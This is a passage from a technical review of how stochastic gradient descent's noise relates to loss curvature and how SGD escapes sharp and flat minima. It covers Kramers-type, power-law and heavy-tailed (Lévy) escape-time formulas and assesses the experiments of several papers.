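Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) raise this objection in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. Each training example has one fixed label, so a perfect match between predictions and labels requires a probability of 1 for every label, which cross-entropy approaches only as the weights grow without limit. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that practical training is unlikely to meet the conditions under which the empirical Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) write in *On the interplay between noise and curvature* that some earlier work is limited because it confuses the Fisher matrix, the Hessian and the gradient covariance.

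The relation $C=H/B$ can also hold at only one scale of the loss, because doubling the loss doubles $H$ but quadruples $C$. It cannot hold at a saddle, where $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, because a covariance matrix never has one. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama avoid this problem by replacing negative eigenvalues with their absolute values near a saddle, but the derivation through the Fisher matrix does not support this extra assumption.

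### Measurements of the noise

The relation is nevertheless fairly accurate in small networks. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama trained a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST images of handwritten digits and compared the elements of $C$ with those of $H/B$ along the Hessian's eigenvectors. The correlation was as high as 0.999, and the relation held roughly even in a network with random weights. On Avila, a dataset of page measurements from a medieval Bible, the best-fitting factor between $C$ and $H/B$ was 1.004.

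A correlation of 0.999 does not show that two quantities are proportional. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its correlation with $x^{1.14}$ is also 0.999. Zhang and colleagues looked for a power law, $C_{ii}\propto H_{ii}^{\gamma}$, across the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, one fully connected layer at a time. With cross-entropy, for which the Fisher argument predicts $\gamma=1$, the exponents ranged from 1.08 to 1.51, with a value of 1.14 for a fully connected network on MNIST with all ten digits. With squared error, to which the Fisher argument does not apply, they were close to 1 (0.96 to 1.12).

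Zhang and colleagues explain this through the Hessians of single examples. The Hessian of the loss is the average of these matrices, while the noise covariance is approximately proportional to the average of their squares. Examples with unusually large curvature therefore count for more in the noise than in the Hessian. If these examples also line up with the directions of highest curvature in the whole loss, the noise grows faster than the curvature, as happened with cross-entropy but not with squared error. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any such power law must have an exponent between 1 and 2 near a minimum where no example has negative curvature.

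An exponent above 1 would strengthen SGD's preference for flat basins, but Zhang and colleagues compared directions within one trained layer, whereas the escape argument compares different minima. Their layers had about 2,500 weights each, and the exponent varied from layer to layer, so several layers combined did not follow a single power law.

For larger networks, the evidence concerns alignment between noise and curvature, a looser property that does not establish proportionality. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, measured how much of the noise lies in steep directions, dividing by the loss because the noise shrinks as the loss does. In VGG-19 and ResNet-110, image networks of 19 and 110 layers trained on CIFAR-10, this measure stayed clearly positive throughout training and barely depended on network size, so the noise in steep directions does not fade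 away as networks grow.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the noise matters. Start at a minimum and let the optimiser run for a short time $t$. With noise covariance $\Sigma$ in the SDE, the loss rises on average by

$$\frac t2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma),$$

which is the noise in each direction multiplied by the curvature there, added up. Take a minimum with one direction of curvature 10 and 99 directions of curvature 0.01. Noise with total variance 1, spread evenly, gives $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=0.11$. The same amount of noise, shared out in proportion to curvature, gives 9.1, so the loss climbs about 80 times faster. Uniform noise wastes nearly all its strength on directions in which moving costs almost nothing.

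They then trained a network with 11,330 parameters on 1,200 small images of clothing, 200 with random labels. Full-batch gradient descent ran for 3,000 steps and reached a sharp minimum with perfect training accuracy. From there, SGD moved to flatter minima with higher test accuracy. Gradient descent with artificial Gaussian noise concentrated in the 20 leading directions of either the noise covariance or the Hessian did the same. When the noise had the same total size but was spread equally over all directions, gradient descent stayed at the sharp minimum.

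On VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, SGD again generalised better than gradient descent with uniform noise. Zhu and colleagues did not test the Hessian-shaped noise on this network because it required too much computation, so the experiment does not show which property of SGD's noise made the difference. Their quantity $\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)$ also describes only the start of a climb out of a basin, and the time SGD takes to cross a barrier has to be calculated separately.

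### The escape formula for SGD

With $C=H/B$, the noise strength along a direction of curvature $h$ is $D=\eta h/(2B)$. The variance of the optimiser's position around the minimum, $D/h$, is then $\eta/(2B)$ whatever the curvature. In the two-basin example, the standard deviation is 0.022 in both basins. The sharp basin's edge is 0.1 from its minimum, or 4.5 standard deviations, while the flat basin's edge is 0.32 from its minimum, or 14 standard deviations.

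Xie, Sato and Sugiyama turn this into an escape time by repeating Kramers' derivation with two noise strengths: $D_a=\eta h_a/(2B)$ near the minimum and $D_b=\eta|h_b|/(2B)$ near the saddle. The noise has strength $D_a$ for a fraction $s$ of the climb, measured in loss, and strength $D_b$ for the rest. The exponent $\Delta L/D$ therefore splits into $s\Delta L/D_a+(1-s)\Delta L/D_b$, and the mean escape time is

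$$\bar\tau=\frac{2\pi}{|h_b|}\,e^{K},\qquad K=\frac{2B}{\eta}\left(s\,\frac{\Delta L}{h_a}+(1-s)\,\frac{\Delta L}{|h_b|}\right).$$

Time is again the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, and $h_a$ and $h_b$ are the curvatures along the direction of escape. The curvature of the minimum no longer appears in the factor in front, so the minimum affects the result only through the exponent. The curvature appeared in that factor before because sharp wells held fewer copies of the optimiser, but here the copies spread equally far in every well. With many parameters, the determinants that compared the basin's width with the width of the pass cancel for the same reason.

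If the noise stays as strong during the climb as it is at the minimum ($s=1$), the logarithm of the escape time is roughly $2B\Delta L/(\eta h_a)$. Xie, Wang and colleagues derive a version for Adam that replaces the curvature $h_a$ with its square root. For SGD in the example, $2B\Delta L/\eta=100$, so the logarithm is roughly 10 in the sharp basin and 100 in the flat one, whereas uniform noise gave 10 in both.

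The saddle term weakens this contrast because the two basins share a saddle, so the noise near the top of the climb is the same from either side. With a saddle curvature of $-10$, the sharp basin's exponent is 10 for any $s$ and the flat basin's is $10+90s$.

| Noise | Exponent, sharp basin | Exponent, flat basin | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, $D=0.005$ | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Follows curvature, $s=0.1$ | 10 | 19 | 8,100 |
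| Follows curvature, $s=0.5$ | 10 | 55 | $3\times10^{19}$ |
| Follows curvature, $s=1$ | 10 | 100 | $10^{39}$ |

The preference for the flat basin is exponential for any $s$ above zero, but its size depends almost entirely on $s$, which the theory does not determine. The relation between noise and curvature is also weakest in the middle of the climb. Along a smooth path from a minimum to a saddle, the curvature passes through zero as it goes from positive to negative. If the noise were exactly proportional to the size of the curvature, it would vanish there while the gradient still pushed the parameters back, and the SDE could never get across. Using two fixed noise strengths avoids this problem but doesn't solve it. Real gradient noise presumably doesn't vanish at that point, in which case its strength there must come from something other than $H/B$.

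Selectivities this large also have little effect on a run of ordinary length that starts in the sharp basin. SGD needs about 140,000 steps to leave that basin, as it did under uniform noise, and its chance of being in the flat basin after 100,000 steps is 51% for $s=0.5$ or more, compared with 47% under uniform noise. The effect is larger for a run that starts in the flat basin, which almost certainly stays there, compared with 85% of the time under uniform noise.

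### Large batches and small learning rates

The exponent depends on the batch size and the learning rate only through their ratio $B/\eta$, and doubling this ratio doubles the exponent. The table shows the effect in the two-basin example.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Exponent, sharp basin | Mean steps to leave the sharp basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 140,000 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 3 billion |
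| 100 | 0.05 | 20 | 6 billion |
| 50 | 0.05 | 10 | 280,000 |

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama use this to explain why training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima. The number of steps needed to leave a sharp minimum grows exponentially with the batch size, and training runs are too short for that. The same result also explains why practitioners raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, since doing so leaves the exponent unchanged.

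That remedy stops working if the learning rate is too large. The formula misses this limit because it comes from a continuous-time model, in which no step can overshoot. With a batch size of 200 and a learning rate of 0.2, the sharp basin's exponent is still 10, but $\eta h$ is 2, so even noise-free descent on the parabola jumps from one side of the minimum to the other without getting closer.

If training lasted long enough to reach its long-run distribution, larger batches would also make SGD favour flat minima more strongly. With $s=1$, doubling the batch size doubles the gap between the two exponents from 90 to 180. Researchers usually observe instead that small batches and high learning rates lead to flatter minima, and the formula can explain this only if runs are too short for large-batch SGD to escape.

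*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this explanation in which the landscape changes during training. In its two-valley model, the valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises as the loss falls, until crossings stop. On a fixed landscape, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. But stronger noise also lets crossings continue until later in training, when the preference is stronger, and in the model this second effect is larger.

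Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. At several points in each run they removed the noise by running full-batch gradient descent to the nearest minimum, then compared which test images the resulting networks misclassified. These errors eventually stopped changing much. With larger $\eta/B$ this happened later, measured in learning rate times steps, and the runs ended in flatter minima. Test accuracy differed only slightly between settings, so the experiment is better evidence about flatness than about generalisation.

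### The tests of the formula

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama also tested the formula directly. It predicts that the logarithm of the mean escape time is linear in the batch size, in one over the learning rate and in one over the curvature. With 100 runs per setting, the results lay close to straight lines in all three cases.

One test used the Styblinski–Tang function in 10 dimensions, a standard test function for optimisers:

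$$f(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(\theta_i^4-16\theta_i^2+5\theta_i\right).$$

The function has two valleys along each coordinate, separated by a ridge at 0.157. Each "training example" was a random Gaussian shift of the function, so sampling examples produced gradient noise as it does in a network. Runs started at $-2.9$ in every coordinate, the bottom of the deeper valley, and ended when they crossed the ridge.

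The other main tests used fully connected networks of depth 2 and width 10 on four small tabular datasets: Avila, measurements of banknotes, recordings of fetal heart rates, and sensor readings from electric motors. They first trained each network for 200 to 1,000 passes through the data to get close to a minimum. Then, as in their uniform-noise tests, a run ended once any parameter had moved more than 0.05. They multiplied every curvature by $k$ by replacing $f(\theta)$ with $f(\sqrt k\,\theta)$, and rescaled the 0.05 boundary to match.

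Rescaling changes curvature without changing barrier heights, but it also multiplies every gradient by $\sqrt k$, and so multiplies the noise covariance by $k$. Noise and curvature therefore rise together by construction, whether or not two different minima of a real network would differ in that way, which makes the sharpness test less informative than it seems. Substituting $\phi=\sqrt k\,\theta$ turns SGD on the rescaled loss with learning rate $\eta$ into SGD on the original loss with learning rate $k\eta$. Varying the sharpness is therefore the same experiment as varying the learning rate, as long as the boundary rescales exactly.

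A further weakness of the network tests is that reaching their boundary may not require crossing a barrier. On a parabola, which has no barrier, with noise that follows the curvature, the mean time to move a distance $w$ from the minimum has the exponent $Bw^2/\eta$. If the boundary shrinks with the rescaling, this becomes $Bw^2/(k\eta)$, so a parabola would produce the same three straight lines. The network results support the claim that SGD's excursions from a minimum have the predicted size, but they are consistent with there being no barriers at all. The Styblinski–Tang runs are the better test of escape because they cross a real ridge.

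The networks also have at most several hundred parameters, and many of the runs used a batch size of 1. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama find that gradient noise is approximately Gaussian only for batches larger than about 16, so in those runs the formula worked even though its derivation assumes Gaussian noise. It could therefore be robust to the shape of the noise. The tests do not show that a network with millions of parameters has separate basins with suitable barriers, or that its sharper basins have proportionally stronger noise.

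### The assumptions behind the formula

Like the uniform-noise result, the formula holds only when the noise is weak, with $\Delta L/D$ above about 6. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama point out that late training with a typical learning rate of 0.01 and batch size of 128 meets this condition whenever the barrier height is more than $2.3\times10^{-4}$ times the curvature. The condition is easy to satisfy, but escapes then become very slow. With those settings, the exponent for the sharp basin in the example is 128. Even at a learning rate of 0.1, a mean escape time below 100,000 steps requires an exponent below about 10, if the saddle's curvature is $-10$. For a run of that length, the formula is therefore both reliable and relevant only for exponents between about 6 and 10.

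Some escapes are much quicker. Wu and colleagues trained with full-batch gradient descent to a sharp minimum, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate, and SGD reached a region of high loss within about 10 steps. They argue that escape times exponential in the barrier height cannot explain this. Instead, they propose that the minimum is unstable for SGD because the Hessian is too large for the learning rate and batch size, so each disturbance produces a larger one. For squared error, stability requires the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, to be at most about $\sqrt B/\eta$. In the two-basin example this limit is 100, so the sharp basin, with curvature 10, is well within the stable range, and SGD can leave it only by a rare climb over the barrier. Because instability is a different mechanism from barrier crossing, a quick exit from a sharp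 minimum is not evidence for Kramers' formula.

The formula also assumes near-equilibrium, meaning that SGD settles in a basin before leaving it and the basin does not change in the meantime. The experiments of Yang and colleagues suggest that SGD moves between valleys early, while the loss is still falling. In most of their settings, the network was already in its final valley by the time it classified the whole training set correctly. The covariance relation is also hardest to justify at that stage, because it drops the mean gradient from $C$ while that gradient is still large. Their model keeps a weaker form of the assumption, in which SGD equilibrates between the valleys faster than the landscape changes, until crossings stop.

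The theorem describes a single path through a single saddle, but several paths are easy to include because their escape rates add. The path matters more than it did under uniform noise, because the exponent depends on the curvature along the direction of escape. If the sharp basin also had a direction of curvature 1 with its own saddle, the barrier in that direction would have to be only 0.005 high, a tenth of the barrier in the steep direction, to give an exponent of 10. SGD therefore tends to leave through the steep directions, even over much higher barriers. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama conclude that the choice between minima takes place in the few directions with large curvature. Their formula does not cover the nearly flat low-loss paths that connect many minima of large networks, because SGD's noise along those paths is close to zero and there is no barrier to put in the exponent.

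## Gradient noise that shrinks with the loss

The relation $C\approx H/B$ does not contain the loss, so it must fail at a minimum with zero training loss. Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*. No example's loss can be negative, so if the average is zero, every example's loss is zero. Each loss is then at its lowest possible value, where its gradient is also zero. The gradient is therefore zero for every batch, and there is no gradient noise however steep the minimum is. For squared error, the noise shrinks to zero in proportion to the loss.

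### Where the factor of the loss comes from

Squared error gives example $i$ the penalty $\ell_i=\frac12(f_i-y_i)^2$, where $f_i$ is the network's output and $y_i$ the target. The gradient is $(f_i-y_i)\nabla f_i$, and therefore

$$\nabla\ell_i\nabla\ell_i^{\top}=2\,\ell_i\,\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}.$$

Near a minimum, the noise covariance is the average of these products divided by $B$. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, simplify the average with a decoupling assumption: across the training examples, the penalty $\ell_i$ is uncorrelated with the matrix $\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}$. The average of the product is then the product of the averages:

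$$C(\theta)\approx\frac{2L(\theta)}{B}\,G,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla f_i\nabla f_i^{\top}\approx H(\theta^*).$$

The Hessian of a squared-error loss is $G$ plus a term that weights the output's second derivatives by the errors $f_i-y_i$. Mori and colleagues drop this term because it adds little to the large eigenvalues, which matter most for escape. They also treat $G$ as constant throughout the basin.

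The new formula fixes two problems with $H/B$. Doubling the loss now quadruples both sides, and $G$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so the noise does not vanish partway up the climb, where the curvature of the loss passes through zero. The two formulas agree when the loss is 0.5.

Decoupling fails if the examples the network gets most wrong are also the ones to which its output is most sensitive. Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, call the approximation a heuristic and reject it as a description of the whole covariance matrix. Wu and colleagues agree that it cannot hold in general, but prove that it is exact at a minimum for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. Ziyin and colleagues derive the same formula by assuming instead that every example's penalty is close to the average, but Wu and colleagues find that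 this is never true in practice.

Wang and Wu prove a weaker property for linear models and two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, namely that the noise raises the loss at a rate within a constant factor of what the formula predicts, however many parameters there are. Escape depends on the noise in one particular direction, and their proof for that case covers only linear models.

The experimental support comes from small networks. Mori and colleagues trained a network to separate odd from even MNIST digits and compared the exact average with the decoupled one. At the start, after 50 passes through the data and after 500, the two matrices had similar eigenvalue distributions except for the smallest eigenvalues, though their eigenvectors could still differ. They also trained a fully connected network on images of clothing and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the total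 noise fell in proportion to the loss, but earlier it did not, because $G$ was still changing.

### Changing the clock

Along a direction of curvature $h$, the noise strength is now $D=\eta hL(\theta)/B$. It changes from point to point, so Kramers' derivation no longer applies directly. Mori and colleagues get around this by measuring time on a clock that runs at a speed equal to the current loss:

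$$du=L(\theta)\,dt.$$

In a short interval the gradient moves the parameters by

$$-\nabla L\,dt=-\frac{\nabla L}{L}\,du=-\nabla(\log L)\,du,$$

and the noise adds a variance of

$$2D\,dt=\frac{2\eta h}{B}\,L\,dt=\frac{2\eta h}{B}\,du.$$

In the rescaled time, SGD descends the logarithm of the loss, and the noise has constant strength $\eta h/B$ in each direction, independent of the loss. Rescaling time changes when the parameters reach each point but not the path they take, so they leave the basin through the same saddle.

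The logarithm of the loss has the same minima and saddles as the loss, but different barriers. If the loss is $L_*$ at the minimum and $L_s$ at the saddle, the barrier of the log loss is $\log L_s-\log L_*=\log(L_s/L_*)$. It depends on the ratio of the two losses instead of their difference, and for fixed $L_s$ it grows without limit as $L_*$ approaches zero.

### The power-law escape rate

Kramers' exponential, with this barrier and this noise strength, becomes

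$$e^{\log(L_s/L_*)\,\cdot\,B/(\eta h_a)}=\left(\frac{L_s}{L_*}\right)^{B/(\eta h_a)}.$$

Mori and colleagues include the other steep directions and convert back to ordinary time. The mean escape time is then

$$\bar\tau=\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_a|h_b|}}\left(\frac{L_s}{L_*}\right)^{\frac{B}{\eta h_a}+1-\frac n2}.$$

Here $n$ is the effective dimension, the number of Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum that are clearly above zero. The escape rate $1/\bar\tau$ is a power of the loss ratio, which is why it is called a "power law". The escape time is still exponential in $B/\eta$. The derivation assumes weak noise and a basin whose steep directions stay the same from the minimum to the saddle.

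In the sharp basin of the two-basin example, with $n=1$, the power is $100/(0.1\times10)+1-\frac12=100.5$. The barrier height is 0.05 in every row of the table, and only the loss at the minimum changes. The exponent is the power multiplied by $\log(L_s/L_*)$.

| Loss at minimum | Loss at saddle | Exponent, sharp basin | Mean steps to leave sharp basin | Exponent, flat basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
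| 0.5 | 0.55 | 9.6 | 91,000 | 95 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 22 | 34 billion | 223 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 70 | $10^{31}$ | 693 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 180 | $10^{79}$ | 1,793 |

The exponent in the first row is close to the 10 that $C=H/B$ gave, as expected at a loss of 0.5. In the third row, the noise at the minimum is ten times weaker, which alone would raise the exponent from 10 to 100. But the noise doubles between the minimum and the saddle, which reduces the exponent to 70.

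SGD therefore stays far longer in low-loss minima than in high-loss minima with the same curvature and barrier height. It leaves the sharp basin within 100,000 steps on average only if the barrier is lower than about a tenth of the loss at the minimum. At a loss of 0.001, that means a barrier below about 0.0001. Any escapes in a run of this length should happen early, while the loss is high.

The formula also implies that premise 2, that SGD leaves sharp basins sooner than flat ones, is reliable only for minima with similar losses. Suppose the two basins share a saddle with a loss of 0.55, and the flat minimum has a loss of 0.5. If the sharp minimum has a loss below about 0.21, SGD stays longer in the sharp basin than in the flat one.

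### Zero loss, and too many steep directions

At zero loss the noise vanishes, so the escape time is infinite. The formula based on $H/B$ gives a finite escape time there, and Ziyin and colleagues criticise Xie, Sato and Sugiyama's theory for this. Vanishing noise also lets SGD settle without a decaying learning rate. *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part I* (2021) analyses noise whose variance is at most proportional to the loss, and finds that the learning rate can stay constant if it is small enough.

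Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes this. It usually moves the minimum to a point where the network doesn't fit the data perfectly, so some noise remains there. Ziyin and colleagues show that the covariance of this noise includes a term that is absent without weight decay. (SGD may also move along a connected valley of low loss, which requires no escape.)

A zero-loss minimum can also be unstable. Suppose that $n$ directions have the same curvature $h$ and that SGD is a small distance $r$ from the minimum. The loss there is $\frac12hr^2$, so the noise in each direction has variance $h^2r^2/B$. After one step the mean squared distance is

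$$r^2\left[(1-\eta h)^2+\frac{n\,\eta^2h^2}{B}\right].$$

If the bracket is greater than 1, this distance grows at every step, which is the instability that Wu and colleagues describe. The bracket is below 1 only if $n<B\left(\frac{2}{\eta h}-1\right)$. With the settings of the two-basin example, the limit on $n$ is 100 directions at curvature 10 and 1,900 at curvature 1.

Mori and colleagues find a similar limit from the escape formula. The power of $L_s/L_*$ is positive only if

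$$n<n_c=2\left(\frac{B}{\eta h_a}+1\right),$$

which gives 202 directions for the sharp basin and 2,002 for the flat one. Beyond the limit, a higher barrier no longer holds SGD for longer. When all the steep directions have the same curvature $h$, the long-run density of the parameters is proportional to $L^{-(1+B/(\eta h))}$, which falls off as a power of the distance from the minimum. The volume of space at a given distance increases faster the more directions there are. With $n_c$ or more steep directions, the volume wins, and SGD spends its time far from the minimum. For the sharp basin this limit is twice the one from the single-step calculation, because the SDE ignores the size of SGD's steps.

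Below the limit, additional steep directions have a modest effect. Each one lowers the power by a half. With ten steep directions instead of one, the exponent in the third row of the table falls from 70 to 67. They help SGD escape because the noise in every direction grows with the total loss, so an excursion in one steep direction strengthens the noise in all the others.

This may also be why SGD does not always leave along the sharpest direction. Wang and Wu show that when SGD escapes from a sharp minimum, much of its movement is along flatter directions, whereas full-batch gradient descent leaves only along the sharpest one.

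### Tests of the power law

Mori and colleagues first tested the formula on linear regression with $d$ parameters and random Gaussian inputs and labels. All the curvatures are close to 1, so the effective dimension is $d$. The loss has one minimum and no barrier to cross, so they measured how long SGD took to first reach a loss of $c$ times the minimum. With a batch size of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted time is proportional to $c^{\,11-d/2}$. The average times over 100 runs followed this prediction, including its dependence on $d$, which earlier escape formulas lack.

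They then tested a network with one hidden layer of 10 units and 7,861 parameters on the odd-or-even digit task. After 100,000 steps its loss had levelled off at about 0.035. They restarted SGD from there with a batch size of 10 and several learning rates, and again timed the first passage above a threshold. The times followed power laws that matched the theory with $n=9$ and $h_a=95.6$, the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

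The value of $n$ was partly fitted. The eigenvalues have no clear gap between large and small, and a formula for the effective dimension gave 12.7, which would lower the predicted power by nearly 2. But one value of $n$ worked at every learning rate, so the results still test the predicted dependence on $\eta$. Both experiments support the claim that excursions in the loss follow a power law, which the escape formula requires, but neither shows SGD crossing a barrier.

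Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, measured crossings of a known barrier. They trained a three-layer linear network of 170 parameters with squared error and enough weight decay to create a poor minimum beside a better one. They ran SGD from the poor minimum 50 times at each of five learning rates. The logarithm of the escape time was linear in $B/\eta$ ($R^2 = 0.991$). The exponential and power-law formulas both predict this line, so the result supports noise-driven escape but doesn't favour either formula.

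The line's slope implied a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the curvature in the other directions. But in Kramers' formula, those curvatures affect only the factor in front of the exponential, which shifts the line without changing its slope. The gap may instead come from their estimate of the noise strength, which they based on the total noise over all directions.

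Meng, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise*, reach a power law without assuming squared error. At a distance $x$ from a minimum they take the noise variance to be $\sigma_g+\sigma_Hx^2$. The first term comes from differences between batch gradients at the minimum, and the second from differences between batch curvatures. They checked this on a small convolutional network and an 18-layer one, each trained on 1,000 images. As they moved one layer's weights away from the minimum, the total noise followed a parabola. In one dimension their escape time is proportional to

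$$\left(1+\frac{2\Delta L}{\kappa\eta\sigma_g}\right)^{\kappa-\frac12},\qquad\kappa=\frac{h_a}{\eta\sigma_H}.$$

For squared error, $\sigma_g=2L_*h_a/B$ and $\sigma_H=h_a^2/B$, so this becomes $(L_s/L_*)^{B/(\eta h_a)-1/2}$. The exponent is one less than in Mori and colleagues' formula (99.5 instead of 100.5 in the sharp basin) because the two papers use different conventions for noise that varies with position. Mori and colleagues' convention matches SGD, which samples its noise before each step. Meng and colleagues stress that a polynomial escape time is much shorter than an exponential one, but a polynomial of degree 100 still gives very long escape times.

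Meng and colleagues simulated a loss with two parameters and several wells, using random shifts of the function as the training examples. They compared SGD with two artificial optimisers whose noise matched SGD's at the minimum. One kept the noise constant, and the other let it grow with the loss. They ran each optimiser 100 times for 500 steps. Only the artificial optimiser with growing noise could match SGD's rate of escape. They tried several growth rates, though, so the match shows that growing noise is sufficient but doesn't test a predicted growth rate.

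They also multiplied the loss by 0.9 to make the wells flatter, and all three optimisers escaped less often. For SGD, scaling the loss this way is equivalent to cutting the learning rate by 10%, so the result is weak evidence about flatness.

### Cross-entropy

Mori and colleagues derive their escape rate only for squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy. For other losses they give a rough argument that the noise is still proportional to the loss. Partway through training, the network fits some examples well and others badly. The well-fitted ones contribute almost nothing to either the loss or the noise, so both are proportional to the share of badly fitted examples. This argument no longer holds once the network fits every example well.

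Their measurements with cross-entropy on the same two image tasks agree with this. The total noise was roughly proportional to the loss in the middle of training, though less clearly than with squared error. When the loss was small, the noise was proportional to its square.

This matches the single-score classifier that gave every correct label a probability of 0.99, where the squared gradient (0.0001) was about the square of the loss (about 0.01). The second derivative was about equal to the loss, so the curvature shrinks as the loss does. The power-law formula assumes a basin of fixed shape, but this one flattens as training continues. Without weight decay there may also be no minimum to escape from, because the loss can keep falling as the weights grow. Mori and colleagues leave open what the faster decline in noise means for escape.

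## Heavy-tailed noise and escape by a single jump

Every escape formula so far assumes Gaussian noise, under which the parameters climb out of the basin in many small steps. If extreme values of the gradient noise are common enough, a single step can take the parameters out of the basin. The escape time then depends on the distance to the basin's edge, not its height, and grows as a power of that distance instead of exponentially. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this as the reason SGD tends to end up in wide minima. Zhou and colleagues later assumed the same kind of noise when they argued that Adam takes longer to escape than SGD. Researchers still disagree about whether gradient noise has such heavy tails.

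### Stable distributions and Lévy motion

A batch gradient is an average over examples. The central limit theorem makes such an average approximately Gaussian if the batch is large and the gradients of single examples have finite variance. A generalised version of the theorem covers variables with infinite variance, whose averages approach an α-stable distribution instead. The symmetric kind, with tail index $\alpha$ and scale $\sigma$, has the characteristic function

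$$\mathbb E\left[e^{i\omega X}\right]=e^{-|\sigma\omega|^{\alpha}},\qquad 0<\alpha\le2.$$

A symmetric $\alpha$-stable variable $X$ with scale $\sigma$ is Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$ when $\alpha=2$. When $\alpha<2$, the probability that $|X|$ exceeds a large value $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$. The mean of $|X|^r$ is then finite only for $r<\alpha$, so the variance is infinite. At $\alpha=1.5$, for large $x$, exceeding $10x$ is only about 32 times as rare as exceeding $x$. A Gaussian variable, by contrast, goes beyond two standard deviations about 5% of the time and beyond twenty less than once in $10^{88}$ draws.

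These variables are called "stable" because the sum of $K$ independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by $K^{1/\alpha}$. Averaging over a batch of 100 therefore shrinks the noise by a factor of 10 at $\alpha=2$, by 4.6 at $\alpha=1.5$ and not at all at $\alpha=1$. Averaging doesn't change $\alpha$, so in this model a larger batch never makes the noise Gaussian.

Lévy motion, written $L^\alpha_t$, takes the place of Brownian motion in the SDE. Its increments over separate intervals are independent, and an increment over a length of time $s$ is α-stable with scale $s^{1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha<2$ its path has jumps, unlike a Brownian path. The $1/\eta$ steps in one unit of time each have noise of scale $\eta\sigma$, which adds up to a scale of $\eta\sigma\cdot\eta^{-1/\alpha}$. The SDE is therefore

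$$d\theta=-\nabla L(\theta)\,dt+\varepsilon\,dL^\alpha_t,\qquad \varepsilon=\eta^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\sigma.$$

### The escape time depends on width

In a one-dimensional basin whose edges both lie at a distance $a$ from the minimum, weak noise produces mostly tiny jumps. The gradient soon undoes them, so the parameters stay close to the minimum nearly all the time. A single jump longer than $a$ takes them out of the basin. Two medium jumps could also let them escape, but only if the second came before the gradient had undone the first, and with weak noise this is much rarer than one long jump.

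The escape time is therefore the waiting time for the first jump longer than $a$. Such jumps arrive at a rate of $\frac2\alpha(\varepsilon/a)^\alpha$ per unit of time, and the mean wait is the inverse of the rate:

$$\bar\tau\approx\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac a\varepsilon\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Peter Imkeller and Ilya Pavlyukevich proved this in 2006 for the limit of weak noise, along with the exponential law for the distribution of escape times. Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues (2019), in *First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, brought the result to SGD. (The factor $\alpha/2$ depends on how one measures the noise scale. With the characteristic function above it would be about 2.5 at $\alpha=1.5$ instead of 0.75, which lengthens every escape time by the same proportion.)

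The formula contains neither the barrier height nor the curvature. Doubling the barrier height squares the exponential factor in Kramers' formula, but it has no effect here if the distance to the edge stays the same.

Dividing by $\eta$ to convert to steps, and inserting the value of $\varepsilon$, gives

$$\text{mean steps to escape}\approx\frac\alpha2\left(\frac{a}{\eta\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

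This also follows from the individual steps. The noise in one step has scale $\eta\sigma$, and the chance that it exceeds $a$ is proportional to $(\eta\sigma/a)^\alpha$. The number of steps to escape is therefore proportional to $\eta^{-\alpha}$, which falls as the learning rate rises, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Rescaled time is less reliable for comparisons because it is proportional to $\eta^{1-\alpha}$, which would rise with the learning rate if $\alpha$ were below 1.

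In the two-basin example, the edges are 0.1 and 0.32 from the minima. Let the gradient noise have scale $\sigma=0.01$, which is small enough for the weak-noise formula.

| Tail index | Steps to leave sharp basin, $\eta=0.1$ | Same basin, $\eta=0.05$ | Steps to leave flat basin, $\eta=0.1$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 150 | 350 | 600 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 750 | 2,100 | 4,200 | 5.6 |
| 1.8 | 3,600 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 7.9 |

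Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give $\Delta L/D=10{,}000$, and SGD would in practice never leave either basin. Heavy-tailed noise makes escape possible within an ordinary run even when the noise is usually very small.

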